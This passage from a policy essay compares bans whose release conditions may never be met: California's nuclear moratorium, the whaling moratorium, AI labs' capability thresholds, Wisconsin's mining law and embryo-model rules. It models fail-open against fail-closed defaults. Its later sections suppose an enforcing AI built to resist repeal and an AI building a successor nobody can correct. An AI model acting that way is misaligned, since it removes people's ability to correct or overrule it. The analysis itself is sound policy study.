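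Inaction therefore has opposite effects at different stages. The ban stays if the federal government never approves a disposal method, but it ends if the legislature never responds to the commission's finding. The drafters protected the process against an indecisive legislature but included no similar protection against federal inaction.

### Why the condition depends on Washington

The utilities Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison challenged the law in 1978. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

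The result depended on the purpose of the ban. Federal law reserves nuclear safety for the federal government but lets states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. The Court held that a state ban based on safety would be invalid. California argued that its concern was economic because, without a settled method of disposal, spent fuel would fill the storage pools at reactors, costs would become unpredictable, and some reactors might have to shut down. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to investigate the legislators' actual motives. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have allowed the ban even if the legislators had feared a meltdown.

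California therefore probably had good reason to rely on a federal decision. The Court noted that the state was not trying to set its own standards for waste disposal. If the legislature had asked a panel of Californian scientists to judge whether disposal was safe, the ban would not have depended on a federal agency, but the courts might well have struck it down.

Congress nearly declared the condition met before anybody had disposed of any waste. In April 1982, the US Senate adopted an amendment by Senator James McClure to a nuclear waste bill. It provided that the new law would satisfy any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House omitted this language, and the bill's manager there explained that the aim was to avoid overriding state law. Congress enacted the House version. If McClure's amendment had survived, California might have had to lift its ban because of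 a sentence in a federal statute. When a condition depends on an outside body, that body can also declare it met too early, although California's ban stayed in place.

### The repository that never opened

The law that Congress passed, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, required the Department of Energy to develop a deep underground repository and start collecting spent fuel by January 31, 1998. The department missed that deadline. Holt (2021), in *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*, a report for Congress, gives most of the later history:

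- In 1987, Congress restricted the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state that strongly opposes the project.
- In June 2008, the Department of Energy applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence.
- In March 2010, the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application. Congress has provided no new money for the project since that financial year.
- In August 2013, a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to continue the review with the money it had left, a date given in Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2018).
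- In October 2014, NRC staff concluded that the design would meet safety and environmental standards after the repository was permanently sealed.
- In January 2015, the staff advised against authorising construction until the department had the necessary land and water rights and a further environmental study was complete.
- In May 2016, the NRC finished that study. It then spent the last of its licensing money on making the project's documents public.

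The NRC's chairman testified in 2015 that completing the process would cost another $330 million, partly for hearings on as many as 300 disputed issues. The first Trump administration asked for funds in three successive budgets, and Congress refused each time. Congress has not repealed the restriction to Yucca Mountain either, so the mountain is still the only candidate the law allows for permanent disposal, and it has no funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

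California's ban thus depends on a series of federal decisions. The Energy Commission cannot make its finding until a federal agency approves a disposal method. The NRC needs money to finish reviewing the only candidate, and Congress has neither provided it nor authorised another site. The ban can continue without anyone in Washington wanting it to, and most of the people involved have probably never considered it.

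The deadlock may be starting to ease. In January 2026, the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include disposal sites. It received 28 applications from 26 states, and in July it announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho (*'Yucca Mountain is dead'*, Pahrump Valley Times). The department has said it expects Congress would need to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only site. By then, more than 95,000 metric tons of nuclear waste had accumulated around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). The Supreme Court's 1983 opinion gave a figure of about 8,000 metric tons for spent fuel.

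### Attempts to change the ban

California's legislature could repeal the ban without waiting for federal action, and several members have recently tried to narrow it. A 2025 bill, AB 305, would have exempted reactors of up to 300 megawatts, according to BillTrack50 (2025). It died in January 2026 without a committee vote. Another bill, AB 1757, would have amended the same sections of the law. FastDemocracy's *AB 1757* (2026) records that it failed in committee in April 2026, though the committee agreed to reconsider it.

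A third bill became law in a much weaker form. In February 2026, Assembly Member Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647, which would have exempted certain reactor designs. Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) said this would effectively end the ban. Shortly before its first committee hearing in April, the bill became a request for a study. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version, which was filed as law on September 30. It requires the Energy Commission to assess the potential of new nuclear plants by January 1, 2028, and leaves the ban in place.

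The ban had made it harder to study whether the ban itself was still a good idea. In 2021, California's energy agencies published a report on how the state could reach 100% clean electricity. According to Calderon's statement in California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the agencies accepted that nuclear power counted as clean but left it out of their modelling because of the ban. Legislators therefore lacked an official estimate of what the ban was costing. The new law explicitly allows the agencies to evaluate nuclear power.

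The ban also discourages companies from preparing for its end. In 1983, the Supreme Court noted that a new plant needed 12 to 14 years of planning, and that Pacific Gas and Electric had spent at least $10 million before filing a notice of intent to apply. The law allows the Energy Commission to process applications while the ban lasts, but few companies would spend that much without knowing whether they could build.

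### The case that California's ban is working

Supporters of the ban deny that anything needs repair. Haakon Williams, director of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group that opposed AB 2647, argues that California can lift the ban once there is a way to dispose of the waste. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) quotes him as saying the country is "hardly any closer" to one than in 1976. The Senate committee's analysis also shows that the condition is unmet, since neither the Energy Commission nor the NRC has ever found that a disposal technology has been demonstrated or approved.

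As with the auditors' missing certificates, the question is whether the missing approval still provides information about the problem, and at first it seems to provide very little. The review of Yucca Mountain stopped because of money and Nevada's opposition, after the NRC's staff had reached a favourable conclusion about the design. If the ban were about whether engineers know how to bury waste safely, the missing federal approval would now be weak evidence that they do not.

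But California told the Supreme Court that the ban was about cost. A utility that has to store spent fuel indefinitely faces much the same costs whether politics or geology blocks a repository. By September 2021, the federal government had paid utilities $8.6 billion in damages for failing to collect their fuel. If the ban is about cost, its condition is clear, unmet and still informative, so Williams seems to be right that it works as written. That doesn't settle whether the uncertainty about cost is still large enough to justify a ban. Calderon, who argues for cheap and reliable power, thinks California should reconsider a choice based on the technology and needs of 1976.

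An AI enforcing the same rule would have to know which purpose to use before it could tell whether the condition had become pointless. Even the Supreme Court, with nine experienced judges, preferred to accept the state's account of its own motives.

### Whaling: the science finished and the vote did not follow

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of member governments under a 1946 treaty, sets its own catch limits with advice from its own Scientific Committee, so it has no outside agency to wait for. In 1982, it voted to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero. Supporters of a pause argued that nobody knew enough about whale populations to set safe limits.

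The decision required the IWC to carry out a comprehensive assessment of the ban's effects on whales by 1990 at the latest and to "consider modification" of the zero limits. It required no particular result and set no population size at which hunting could resume. If the governments review the limits without agreeing on new ones, the limits stay at zero.

Changing the International Whaling Commission's catch limits takes three-quarters of the members who vote for or against. The 1982 ban on commercial whaling passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, so it had one more vote than it needed. The same rule now lets slightly more than a quarter of the voting members keep the ban, whatever the scientists report.

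The Scientific Committee was a little late, but it developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for calculating catch limits from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. The scientists tested candidate formulas by simulating a century of hunting and deliberately feeding the formulas poor data to see whether the simulated whales survived. The chosen formula allows no hunting of a population below 54% of its estimated natural size. In 1993, the IWC declined to adopt it, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

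The IWC accepted the formula in 1994 but would not use it until members had also agreed on a Revised Management Scheme, which would add rules for inspecting and observing the hunt. Governments negotiated over this scheme until 2006, when they acknowledged an impasse. A broader attempt at compromise failed in 2010. The ban stayed in place whenever talks broke down, so members who preferred it had little reason to make concessions.

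The demand for inspection was reasonable, even if it was also a delaying tactic. In the 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had concealed well over 100,000 kills, and a formula that relies on catch records needs accurate ones. But the 1982 decision did not require inspection, and nothing limited how many such conditions members could add after the scientists had met the first.

Many governments had also changed their reasons for supporting the ban. At its 2018 meeting in Brazil, the IWC voted 40 to 27 to declare that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity. Better estimates of whale numbers cannot answer that objection. Supporters of the ban could fairly reply that a treaty body may change its position, and that a pause most members now want to keep is a policy rather than a malfunction. At the same meeting, Japan's proposal to allow some commercial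 whaling again failed by 27 votes to 41. It needed 51 of those 68 votes to pass.

Japan then gave notice in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC. Its withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters the next day. The government ended its Antarctic hunt and said it would calculate catch limits by the IWC's method, so a formula that members had declined to use for 25 years went into use outside the IWC. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving. The treaty exempts a government that formally objects to a new limit in time, and Norway had objected to the zero limits.

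### Closed defaults at AI companies

AI companies have also adopted closed defaults, and theirs have been much easier to leave. Their published policies require certain safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities cross a threshold. When tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated the threshold as crossed.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block help with such weapons. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

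OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber capability in February 2026, also as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level, "Critical", and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

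The uncertainty about Astra was therefore resolved in the worrying direction, and OpenAI released the model within a month of the first warning. It could do so because it required safeguards that it considered adequate, which it could build itself, rather than evidence that the model was harmless. A utility in California, by contrast, cannot build a national waste repository to satisfy the Energy Commission.

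These defaults also restricted less, since the filters on Claude Opus 4 blocked help with weapons but allowed most other uses. A nuclear plant or a whale hunt is harder to permit in part. Each company also wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough, so no other body could delay the release by failing to act.

The same control makes the restrictions weaker commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines its ASL levels. In earlier versions, the company had pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that can revise its own rule is unlikely to be trapped by it, but outsiders have less reason to rely on the rule when following it would hurt the company's business.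 The AI examples also cover only months, while the other two cover decades, and the companies earn money by releasing models. The AI examples show that a closed default can avoid deadlock, though perhaps mainly when the party it restricts can decide to lift it.

### What an enforcing AI would make harder

In California and at the IWC, the ban continues unless someone acts to end it, and the people who want it lifted cannot do so alone. The rule about auditors works the same way, because a developer could not reopen a closed auditing institute or change the rule.

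An enforcing AI like Goertzel's Nanny would also remove the ways out people have used. Japan could leave the IWC because membership was voluntary, and Norway could object, but nobody could leave a ban enforced worldwide. California's legislators can repeal their ban by passing another law, though they have so far chosen not to, but the Nanny would be designed to resist repeal. An enforcing AI exists to prevent Anthropic's way out, in which the restricted party rewrites the rule.

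A worldwide, AI-enforced ban on training systems above some capability could also block the research needed to lift it, more than either of the older bans does. California's ban stopped agencies from modelling nuclear power, but engineers elsewhere could still build reactors and study waste. The AI ban might stop auditors from studying the systems whose goals they have to learn to verify. If they could not learn enough from smaller systems, the ban would make its own release condition impossible to meet. Drafters could allow a few supervised experiments, but these would carry some of the danger they wanted to avoid.

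A ban can last a long time and still be working as intended, because verifying the goals of a powerful AI might take a century. From the outside, such a ban could look just like a deadlocked one, since in both cases the AI would keep reporting that the condition was unmet. When Calderon's bill came before California's legislators in 2026, they had to consider which kind of ban they had, and they asked for a study. If the ban were enforced by an AI that nobody could overrule, people could commission the same study but could not act on it.

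## How an open default or a literal reading defeats a ban

A ban can also end too easily, through a loophole release, in which people satisfy or escape the ban's wording while the danger remains. This can happen through an explicit fail-open rule, which allows whatever the ban no longer clearly forbids, or through a literal reading, which counts a condition as met even though meeting it no longer has any bearing on the danger. Software is especially prone to literal readings. In 2016, somebody drained money from The DAO, an investment fund run by code on Ethereum, by a method the code allowed. People can read literally too, and a Wisconsin mining law nearly ended that way. British law on embryo research has a mild form of open default.

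### Wisconsin's "prove it first" law

Copper, zinc and gold often occur in rock that also contains sulfide minerals. When miners crush this rock and leave it exposed to air and water, the sulfides form sulfuric acid, which can carry heavy metals into streams and groundwater. In the 1990s, Exxon proposed a large mine of this kind near Crandon, in the wet north of Wisconsin. In response, a large majority of state legislators from both parties passed a moratorium on such mines in 1998. Wisconsin Public Radio quotes Spencer Black, who wrote the law, as saying that the minerals had been there for hundreds of millions of years and could stay there a few more.

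Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) stops the state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) from issuing a permit to mine a sulfide ore body until it determines two things:

- "a mining operation" in the United States or Canada has worked in acid-generating sulfide ore for at least ten years without polluting water through acid drainage or heavy metals
- "a mining operation" in such ore, in either country, has gone at least ten years since closing without polluting water in those ways

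The act does not say whether one mine has to pass both tests. Let O(x) mean that mine x ran cleanly for ten years, and C(x) that it stayed clean for ten years after closing. The act could mean either of these:

∃x O(x) ∧ ∃y C(y)

∃x (O(x) ∧ C(x))

The first reading allows a different mine to meet each test, and the second requires a single mine with a clean record throughout. Wisconsin DNR's *Status Report on the Review of the Crandon Mine* (1999) acknowledged that the law did not specify which reading applied and adopted the first.

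Neither version can be met by an empty group, unlike a condition that needs every auditor's certificate. If no clean mines exist, the ban stays. The wording "a mining operation" is weak because one unrepresentative example satisfies it.

### A desert, a permafrost site and some foothills

In January 1999, Nicolet Minerals Company, which by then was behind the Crandon project, submitted three mines as examples.

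| Mine | Location | Product | Years of operation | Offered as proof of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin | California | Gold | 1983 onwards, still producing in 1999 | Clean operation |
| Cullaton Lake | Nunavut, Canada | Gold | 1976 to 1985 | Clean closure |
| Sacaton | Arizona | Copper | 1972 to 1984 | Both |

The DNR's reading mattered for Cullaton Lake, which had operated for less than ten years and so could only ever pass the second test. Sacaton was old enough to pass both.

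George Meyer, who ran the DNR when the law passed and had opposed it, later told legislators that his staff had learned nothing about mining at Crandon from visiting the three sites. One was in a desert, one in permafrost and one in the foothills of California's mountains, while Crandon lay at the headwaters of a river.

Citizen groups and some legislators petitioned for rules that would make the law serve its purpose by requiring a single mine, in an environment like that of the proposed mine, to pass both tests. The state's Natural Resources Board unanimously refused in December 1999. Wisconsin DNR's *1997 Act 171* explains that legislators had repeatedly rejected amendments requiring "similar geologic characteristics", wording the department's own staff had suggested. It adds that many of the petition's supporters openly admitted that the law as passed did not clearly achieve its goal.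 The department believed an agency's job was to apply the legislature's wishes, not override them.

The legislature had considered and rejected the stricter test, which is a respectable argument for reading the law literally. The petitioners were asking officials for something they had failed to get by a vote. But the literal reading also meant that two gold mines in a dry or frozen place could in principle be enough to allow a zinc and copper mine among lakes and wetlands.

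In May 2002, the DNR told Nicolet that Sacaton did not yet qualify. The DNR had no reason to think the mine had polluted anything, but it had too little information about the years since closure to draw a conclusion. The company's lawyers, Foley & Lardner, tried to fill the gap with a supplementary report, *Crandon Project Wis. Stats. § 293.50 Compliance Demonstration*. The question never reached the judge who would have decided it, because two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003 and withdrew the application.

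### When "pollution" needs a court

The act's definition of pollution offered another way to meet the condition without meeting its purpose. The act defined pollution as degradation that led to a violation of an environmental law, as determined by a legal proceeding. An official order to correct a problem or an agreed fine also counted, even if the company admitted nothing. Under this definition alone, a mine that poisoned a river would not have polluted it if no legal proceeding, order or fine followed.

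The drafters seem to have anticipated this. They excluded any mine whose operator had gone out of business and left nobody liable. Under a separate definition, they also required monitoring data showing that the mine had not caused significant environmental pollution. Sacaton failed this second test, which was tied more closely to the danger, because it lacked such evidence. The main definition might not have ruled it out.

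A lawsuit over another mine shows that a company can escape penalties for discharges that did reach protected water. The Flambeau mine, near Ladysmith, Wisconsin, produced copper, gold and silver from 1993 to 1997. In 2012, a federal judge found that copper from the site had reached protected waters eleven times without the necessary federal permit. She thought the amounts trivial, praised the company's environmental record and fined it $25 for each discharge. *Wisconsin Resources Protection Council v. Flambeau Mining Company* (Ripple, 2013) reversed her decision on appeal. Because the company had complied with a state mining permit that Wisconsin treated as sufficient, the appeals court held that it could not penalise the company, even if the permit turned out to be invalid.

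The reversal removed the violation without changing the amount of copper in the water. Someone applying the 1998 definition literally could then say that the discharges had never been pollution. This is an inference, since the case did not concern the moratorium, and the monitoring requirement would still have applied. The DNR lists a small stream on the site as impaired by copper and zinc, with the source unknown.

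Certificates can mislead in the same way. In December 2022, the Wisconsin DNR certified the restoration of the site's industrial area (*Certificate Of Completion Of Reclamation Issued To Flambeau Mining Company*, 2022). Emerman (2023), in *The Minnesota Prove It First Bill*, objects that such a certificate shows only that a company carried out its restoration plan, not that the plan worked. Steven Emerman, a mining consultant who supports the bill, wrote the report for a group campaigning to protect wilderness in Minnesota.

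### Repeal, and a stricter copy

Emerman counts eight mines that people put forward, formally or informally, while the Wisconsin law was in force. None qualified, because of contamination or missing data. The literal reading therefore never lifted the ban, and at most it came close to doing so.

It may have weakened the law's political support. In *How Wisconsin can help America make things again* (2017), Tom Tiffany, the state senator who led the campaign for repeal, called it "irrelevant" to judge a Wisconsin proposal by a mine somewhere else. He described the law as requiring "a similar mine", a requirement legislators had rejected. Had they accepted it, his complaint would have been harder to make. The Sierra Club and the Wisconsin Resources Protection Council, which defended the law, replied in *A Briefing Paper on Why Wisconsin's Mining Moratorium Law Should Be Preserved* that no sulfide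 mine had ever operated and closed without polluting, and that an industry's failure to meet a safeguard was no reason to drop it.

Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 499* (2017) passed the Assembly by 53 to 38 and the Senate by 19 to 14. According to Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*, the repeal took effect on July 1, 2018. Sierra Club's *Comparison in brief of WI mining law with 2017 Act 134* (2023) notes that applicants must now use technology "capable" of complying with state law. This new condition requires a prediction instead of the record that the old one required. A prediction can at least concern the proposed mine, as Meyer had wanted, but it is much easier to produce than a record.

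The end of the moratorium did not quickly lead to new mines. WPR reported exploratory drilling in a national forest in July 2025, and noted that nobody had mined metals from sulfide ore in the state since Flambeau closed. Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, says drilling at the Bend deposit in the same forest started in February 2026. Lifting the ban removed only one of several barriers, because a company still needs other permits.

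Minnesota legislators have introduced their own version every year since 2021, and it closes both gaps the petitioners complained about. It would require a single mine to pass both tests, and that mine would have to be in the United States, in a similar climate and at a similar distance from water, and use similar restoration techniques. Emerman finds that none of the nine suggested mines could qualify even with a spotless record, because each is outside the United States, still open, too short-lived or in a climate too unlike Minnesota's. He calculates that a mine that starts operating cleanly in 2023 could not serve as an example before 2043.

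The stricter wording turns the condition into nearly a 20-year ban. By then the example would also be using 20-year-old technology, a problem that Meyer's department raised about the Wisconsin bill in 1997. Requiring the evidence to resemble the case at hand prevents the condition from being met in name only, but it can leave very little evidence that counts.

### Embryo models in Australia and the UK

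Biologists can now grow human stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without using an egg or sperm. Because the laws limit research on embryos, somebody has to decide whether these embryo models count as embryos. That question is about the scope of a ban, not the conditions for lifting it, but the comparison is still useful because two countries faced the same conceptual shift with differently worded laws.

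Many countries forbid scientists to grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. An ordinary embryo reaches both limits at about the same time. An embryo model grown from stem cells has no fertilisation to count from, and it may skip stages. Some simpler models produce streak-like cells without first resembling the earlier stages. In 2023, a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled a 14-day embryo after only eight days. A rule that counted days from the start of the experiment would have let the team grow them for six more days.

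Australia's legal definition of a human embryo covers fertilised eggs and also any entity made by "any other process" that starts organised development and could reach the primitive streak stage or beyond. In 2021, a team led from Monash University announced iBlastoids, structures resembling five-day embryos that it had made by reprogramming adult skin cells. The country's embryo research licensing committee decided that iBlastoids met the second part of this definition, so researchers needed a licence to work on them and the 14-day limit applied.

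That part of the definition depends on potential, which is awkward to test because researchers would have to grow an iBlastoid for about as long as the law allows an embryo to grow to find out whether it can reach the streak stage. Given this doubt, the committee in effect chose restriction.

The UK's law defines an embryo, rather circularly, as a live human embryo, and includes an egg undergoing fertilisation or another process that could produce an embryo. Regulators and lawyers have generally read this as excluding models built from stem cells. A laboratory in Cambridge could therefore work on these models without the licence that a laboratory in Melbourne needed, and the statutory 14-day limit did not apply. In July 2024, a Cambridge research network and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code. It provides for a committee to review projects, asks researchers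 to justify how long they grow a model, and rules out putting one into a womb. It sets no single time limit, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

In 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines, which are not law either. The society stopped sorting embryo models by whether they represent the whole embryo, and said that every three-dimensional model should have a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and proper oversight. It also rejected growing a model to the point where it might survive as a baby.

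Whether the British gap is a loophole depends on why the limit exists. If the limit protects something that could become a person, and no current embryo model could, then leaving the models out is correct. If it is meant to keep scientists from growing anything very like a two-week-old human, the gap defeats its purpose. The Australian drafters avoided some of this problem by defining an embryo partly by what it could become, not only by how it began. A ban on AI could similarly cover any system with a given capability, however it was built, though it would also catch some harmless systems.

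### Who gains from a broken condition

A ban's wording can fail by accident or through poor drafting, but a default also gives people a reason to make it fail. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states might decide when to relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. He expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the condition for relaxing it, whatever the condition's intent. He also expects that somebody might spend resources on keeping the agreement in place after AI development had become safe. For example, if the limit could loosen only after a period without AI-related incidents, an opponent of loosening it could cause some. If a particular state had to join a global AI project before the agreement could end, that state could prolong the agreement by staying out.

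Finke discusses how people manipulate whether someone meets a condition that still works. A default for undefined conditions also gives people a reason to destroy the condition. Under a fail-open default, a developer who cannot persuade the auditors might lobby the government to close the auditors' institute. Under a fail-closed default, an opponent of the technology might lobby for the same closure.

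Suppose the condition would be met with probability q if no one interfered with it. Under an open default, a developer who values the end of the ban at V gains V(1 − q) by making the condition undefined, because the ban would have ended anyway with probability q. Under a closed default, an opponent who values a permanent ban at W gains Wq by doing the same.

| Chance of meeting the condition (q) | Developer's gain under fail-open, V = 100 | Opponent's gain under fail-closed, W = 100 |
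|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |

The figures are invented and leave out the cost of sabotage and the risk of getting caught, but the pattern is a bit worrying. Under an open default, developers are most tempted to sabotage the condition when it is unlikely to be met, which is probably when the technology is hardest to make safe. Opponents are most tempted to do so under a closed default, when the auditors are nearly satisfied.

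V and W need not be equal either. A company might earn a fortune from a lifted ban, while the benefits of keeping one are spread thinly over everybody, so sabotage may be better funded under an open default than under a closed one. But a state or company that already has the dangerous technology could profit enormously from a permanent ban on everybody else.

Contract law has a partial answer, which American lawyers call the prevention doctrine. Someone who wrongfully stops a condition from occurring cannot then rely on its failure. An enforcing AI could follow a similar rule and deny the benefit of the default to whoever broke the condition. But it would have to identify the culprit, and a worldwide ban cannot easily continue for one company and end for the rest. If a government closed the institute to save money, there might be no culprit.

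### The case for letting a ban lapse

A serious moral argument supports an open default. A person whom the AI stops from doing something can reasonably ask why, and what would have to change. If the release condition no longer means anything, the AI cannot say what would have to change, and it may have trouble saying why. It would be using force because of a sentence that nobody understands. John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty. On that view, a ban should lapse if its enforcer cannot meet that burden, and people who still want the ban can argue for a new one.

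Courts act on a related idea when they refuse to punish people for breaking unclear rules. In the Flambeau case, Ripple relied on the principle that a regulator must give fair warning of what it forbids. He quoted an earlier ruling that if a rule's language was faulty, the agency had "the means and obligation to amend" it. The drafter therefore bears the consequences of bad drafting, and is usually best placed to fix it.

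But the Flambeau decision concerned penalties for past discharges. The court left open whether the permit was valid, so it did not establish that the company could keep discharging copper under it. Fair warning protects people from being punished for guessing wrong. An enforcing AI would mostly prevent acts, and someone told beforehand that they may not train a system loses an opportunity but is not punished for a guess.

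International law makes it harder to end a restriction. Finke, who proposes that a new organisation write the conditions for lifting a ban, quotes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, a state cannot leave a treaty merely because of an unforeseen change in circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of its consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations it still has to perform. The burden is on the state that wants to leave, and the outcome depends more on the treaty's basis than on its wording.

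The main weakness in the argument for letting a ban lapse is that it assumes that when the condition for lifting the ban becomes undefined, the reason for the ban disappears too. When a government closes the auditors' institute, the condition becomes undefined, but the systems are as dangerous as before. The reason for the ban is still clear, since the systems might have goals that nobody can verify. The argument is much stronger if people have merged with their machines so thoroughly that "AI system" no longer refers to anything, because then the danger may have disappeared or become something that the ban was never about.

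Even then, letting a ban lapse while people argue for a new one assumes that they will have time to win. Wisconsin could still restore its mining moratorium, and no company opened a mine for years after the repeal. But if the first training run after a lapse produced a system that nobody could stop, a new ban would come too late. Mill's burden of proof is reasonable when the losing side can try again, but it is a poor guide when the act being debated might make that impossible.

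## Weighing permanent deadlock against mistaken release

A closed default may keep a harmless technology banned forever, while an open one may release a dangerous technology. A designer choosing between them can start with a simple estimate of the expected harm from each. The numbers here are invented, but they help show which facts the choice depends on.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the release condition has become undefined. Four quantities matter:

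- s, the chance that lifting the ban would be safe
- L, the loss if people lift the ban and release is unsafe
- G, the value of a safe release
- f, the share of G that people lose because the ban stays

Failing open is a mistake only if release is unsafe, so its expected cost is (1 − s)L. Failing closed is a mistake only if release would have been safe, so its expected cost is s f G. Staying closed is better when

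(1 − s)L > s f G.

Suppose release is 90% likely to be safe and the stakes are equal, so that s = 0.9 and L = G = 1. The expected loss is 0.1 from opening and 0.9f from staying closed, so the two are equal when f is about 0.11. Even though release is probably safe, opening is the better choice only if the ban would waste more than about a ninth of the technology's benefits.

The break-even delay depends on how quickly delay reduces the benefits. If each year of delay loses 0.01% of G, the break-even delay is about 1,100 years. At 1% a year, it is about 11 years. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about how long a broken ban should last.

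The formula assumes that whoever eventually lifts the ban can tell a safe release from an unsafe one. If their new test would miss half the unsafe cases, staying closed prevents only half the expected harm, which halves both break-even delays.

### Whether anyone can reopen the ban

If people have a 1% chance each year of repairing the condition, the expected wait is 100 years. The table shows how the chance of repair affects the result when the loss from opening is 0.1.

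| Yearly loss of G | Yearly chance of repair | Average share of G lost (f) | Cost of staying closed | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.009 | Closed |
| 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.57 | Open |
| 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.045 | Closed |
| Either | None | 1 | 0.9 | Open |

(In the second row, f is below 1 because the repair often comes before the benefits run out.)

If repair is impossible, people lose all of G when release would have been safe, and at s = 0.9 the expected loss from failing closed is nine times that from failing open. A designer would prefer a permanent ban only if they thought an unsafe release was more than nine times as bad as never having the technology.

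Even a small risk of permanent deadlock can change which default is better. Suppose the yearly chance of repair is 1%, but repair also has a yearly chance k of becoming permanently impossible, perhaps because the enforcing AI builds a successor that nobody can correct. The chance that the ban never ends is then k/(k + 0.01). That chance reaches the break-even value of 0.11 when k is about 1 in 800, even if delay does no harm. A designer who wants a closed default therefore has to make permanent deadlock much less likely than repair.

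### The breakdown as evidence

How a condition broke may be evidence about whether release is safe. If people seeking release probably engineered the breakdown, they may have expected to fail an honest test, and s might fall to 0.3. The expected loss would then be 0.7 from opening and at most 0.3 from closing, so the closed default would be better for every f up to 1, even if the ban became permanent.

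Moving s that far takes strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the breakdown would have to be 21 times as likely if release is unsafe as if it is safe. Weaker evidence could still be enough, because with L = G the closed default is better for every f once s is below a half, which requires a ratio of only nine. If a government closed the auditors' institute to save money, the breakdown is hardly evidence about whether release is safe, and s should stay where it was.

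The inference also depends on which default people expected. Under a closed default, the likely saboteurs are opponents of release who fear that the auditors are nearly satisfied, so sabotage would suggest that release was probably safe. If that evidence raised s to 0.97, the break-even delay at a loss of 1% a year would fall from 11 years to about three.

A fail-closed default gives the ban's supporters a reason to sabotage the condition for lifting it, and a fail-open default gives developers a reason to do the same. In either case, the sabotage is evidence for using the other default. An AI could switch defaults when it detected sabotage, but then a developer facing a fail-closed default might break the condition and frame the ban's supporters to get the ban lifted.

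### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a general argument for waiting before doing something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered choices such as whether to develop wild land. People who preserve the land can still build on it if they later learn that it was worth little, but if they build first and learn that it was precious, they cannot get it back. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

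Suppose the same ban has s = 0.9 and L = G = 1, and a year's study would show for certain whether release is safe. The delay forfeits 1% of G.

- Lifting the ban now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- Waiting a year and lifting it whatever the study finds is worth 0.891 − 0.1 = 0.791.
- Waiting a year and lifting it only if the study finds release safe is worth 0.891.

Somebody who ignored the study would lift the ban now, since 0.8 is more than 0.791, but somebody who planned to use its results would wait. The quasi-option value is the 0.1 that the study adds to waiting.

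This argument depends on information arriving while people wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which people learn about the consequences of development over time, whether or not they develop. That is plausible for a forest, which ecologists can study while it stands, but less so for an AI system that the ban stops anyone from building.

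The option-value argument for the closed default also requires waiting to be reversible, which means somebody must still be able to lift the ban later. The OECD notes that the damage a policy prevents can be irreversible, but so can the policy's costs, since some equipment, such as a fishing fleet, has only one use. A deadlocked ban permanently removes the option to lift it. If nobody can lift the ban after the study, the study is worth nothing, and the loss from closing is 0.9 again.

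### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

A permanent ban might seem a much milder outcome than a disaster, since everyone survives it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes this. An existential risk, as he defines it, threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides such catastrophes into four classes:

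- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

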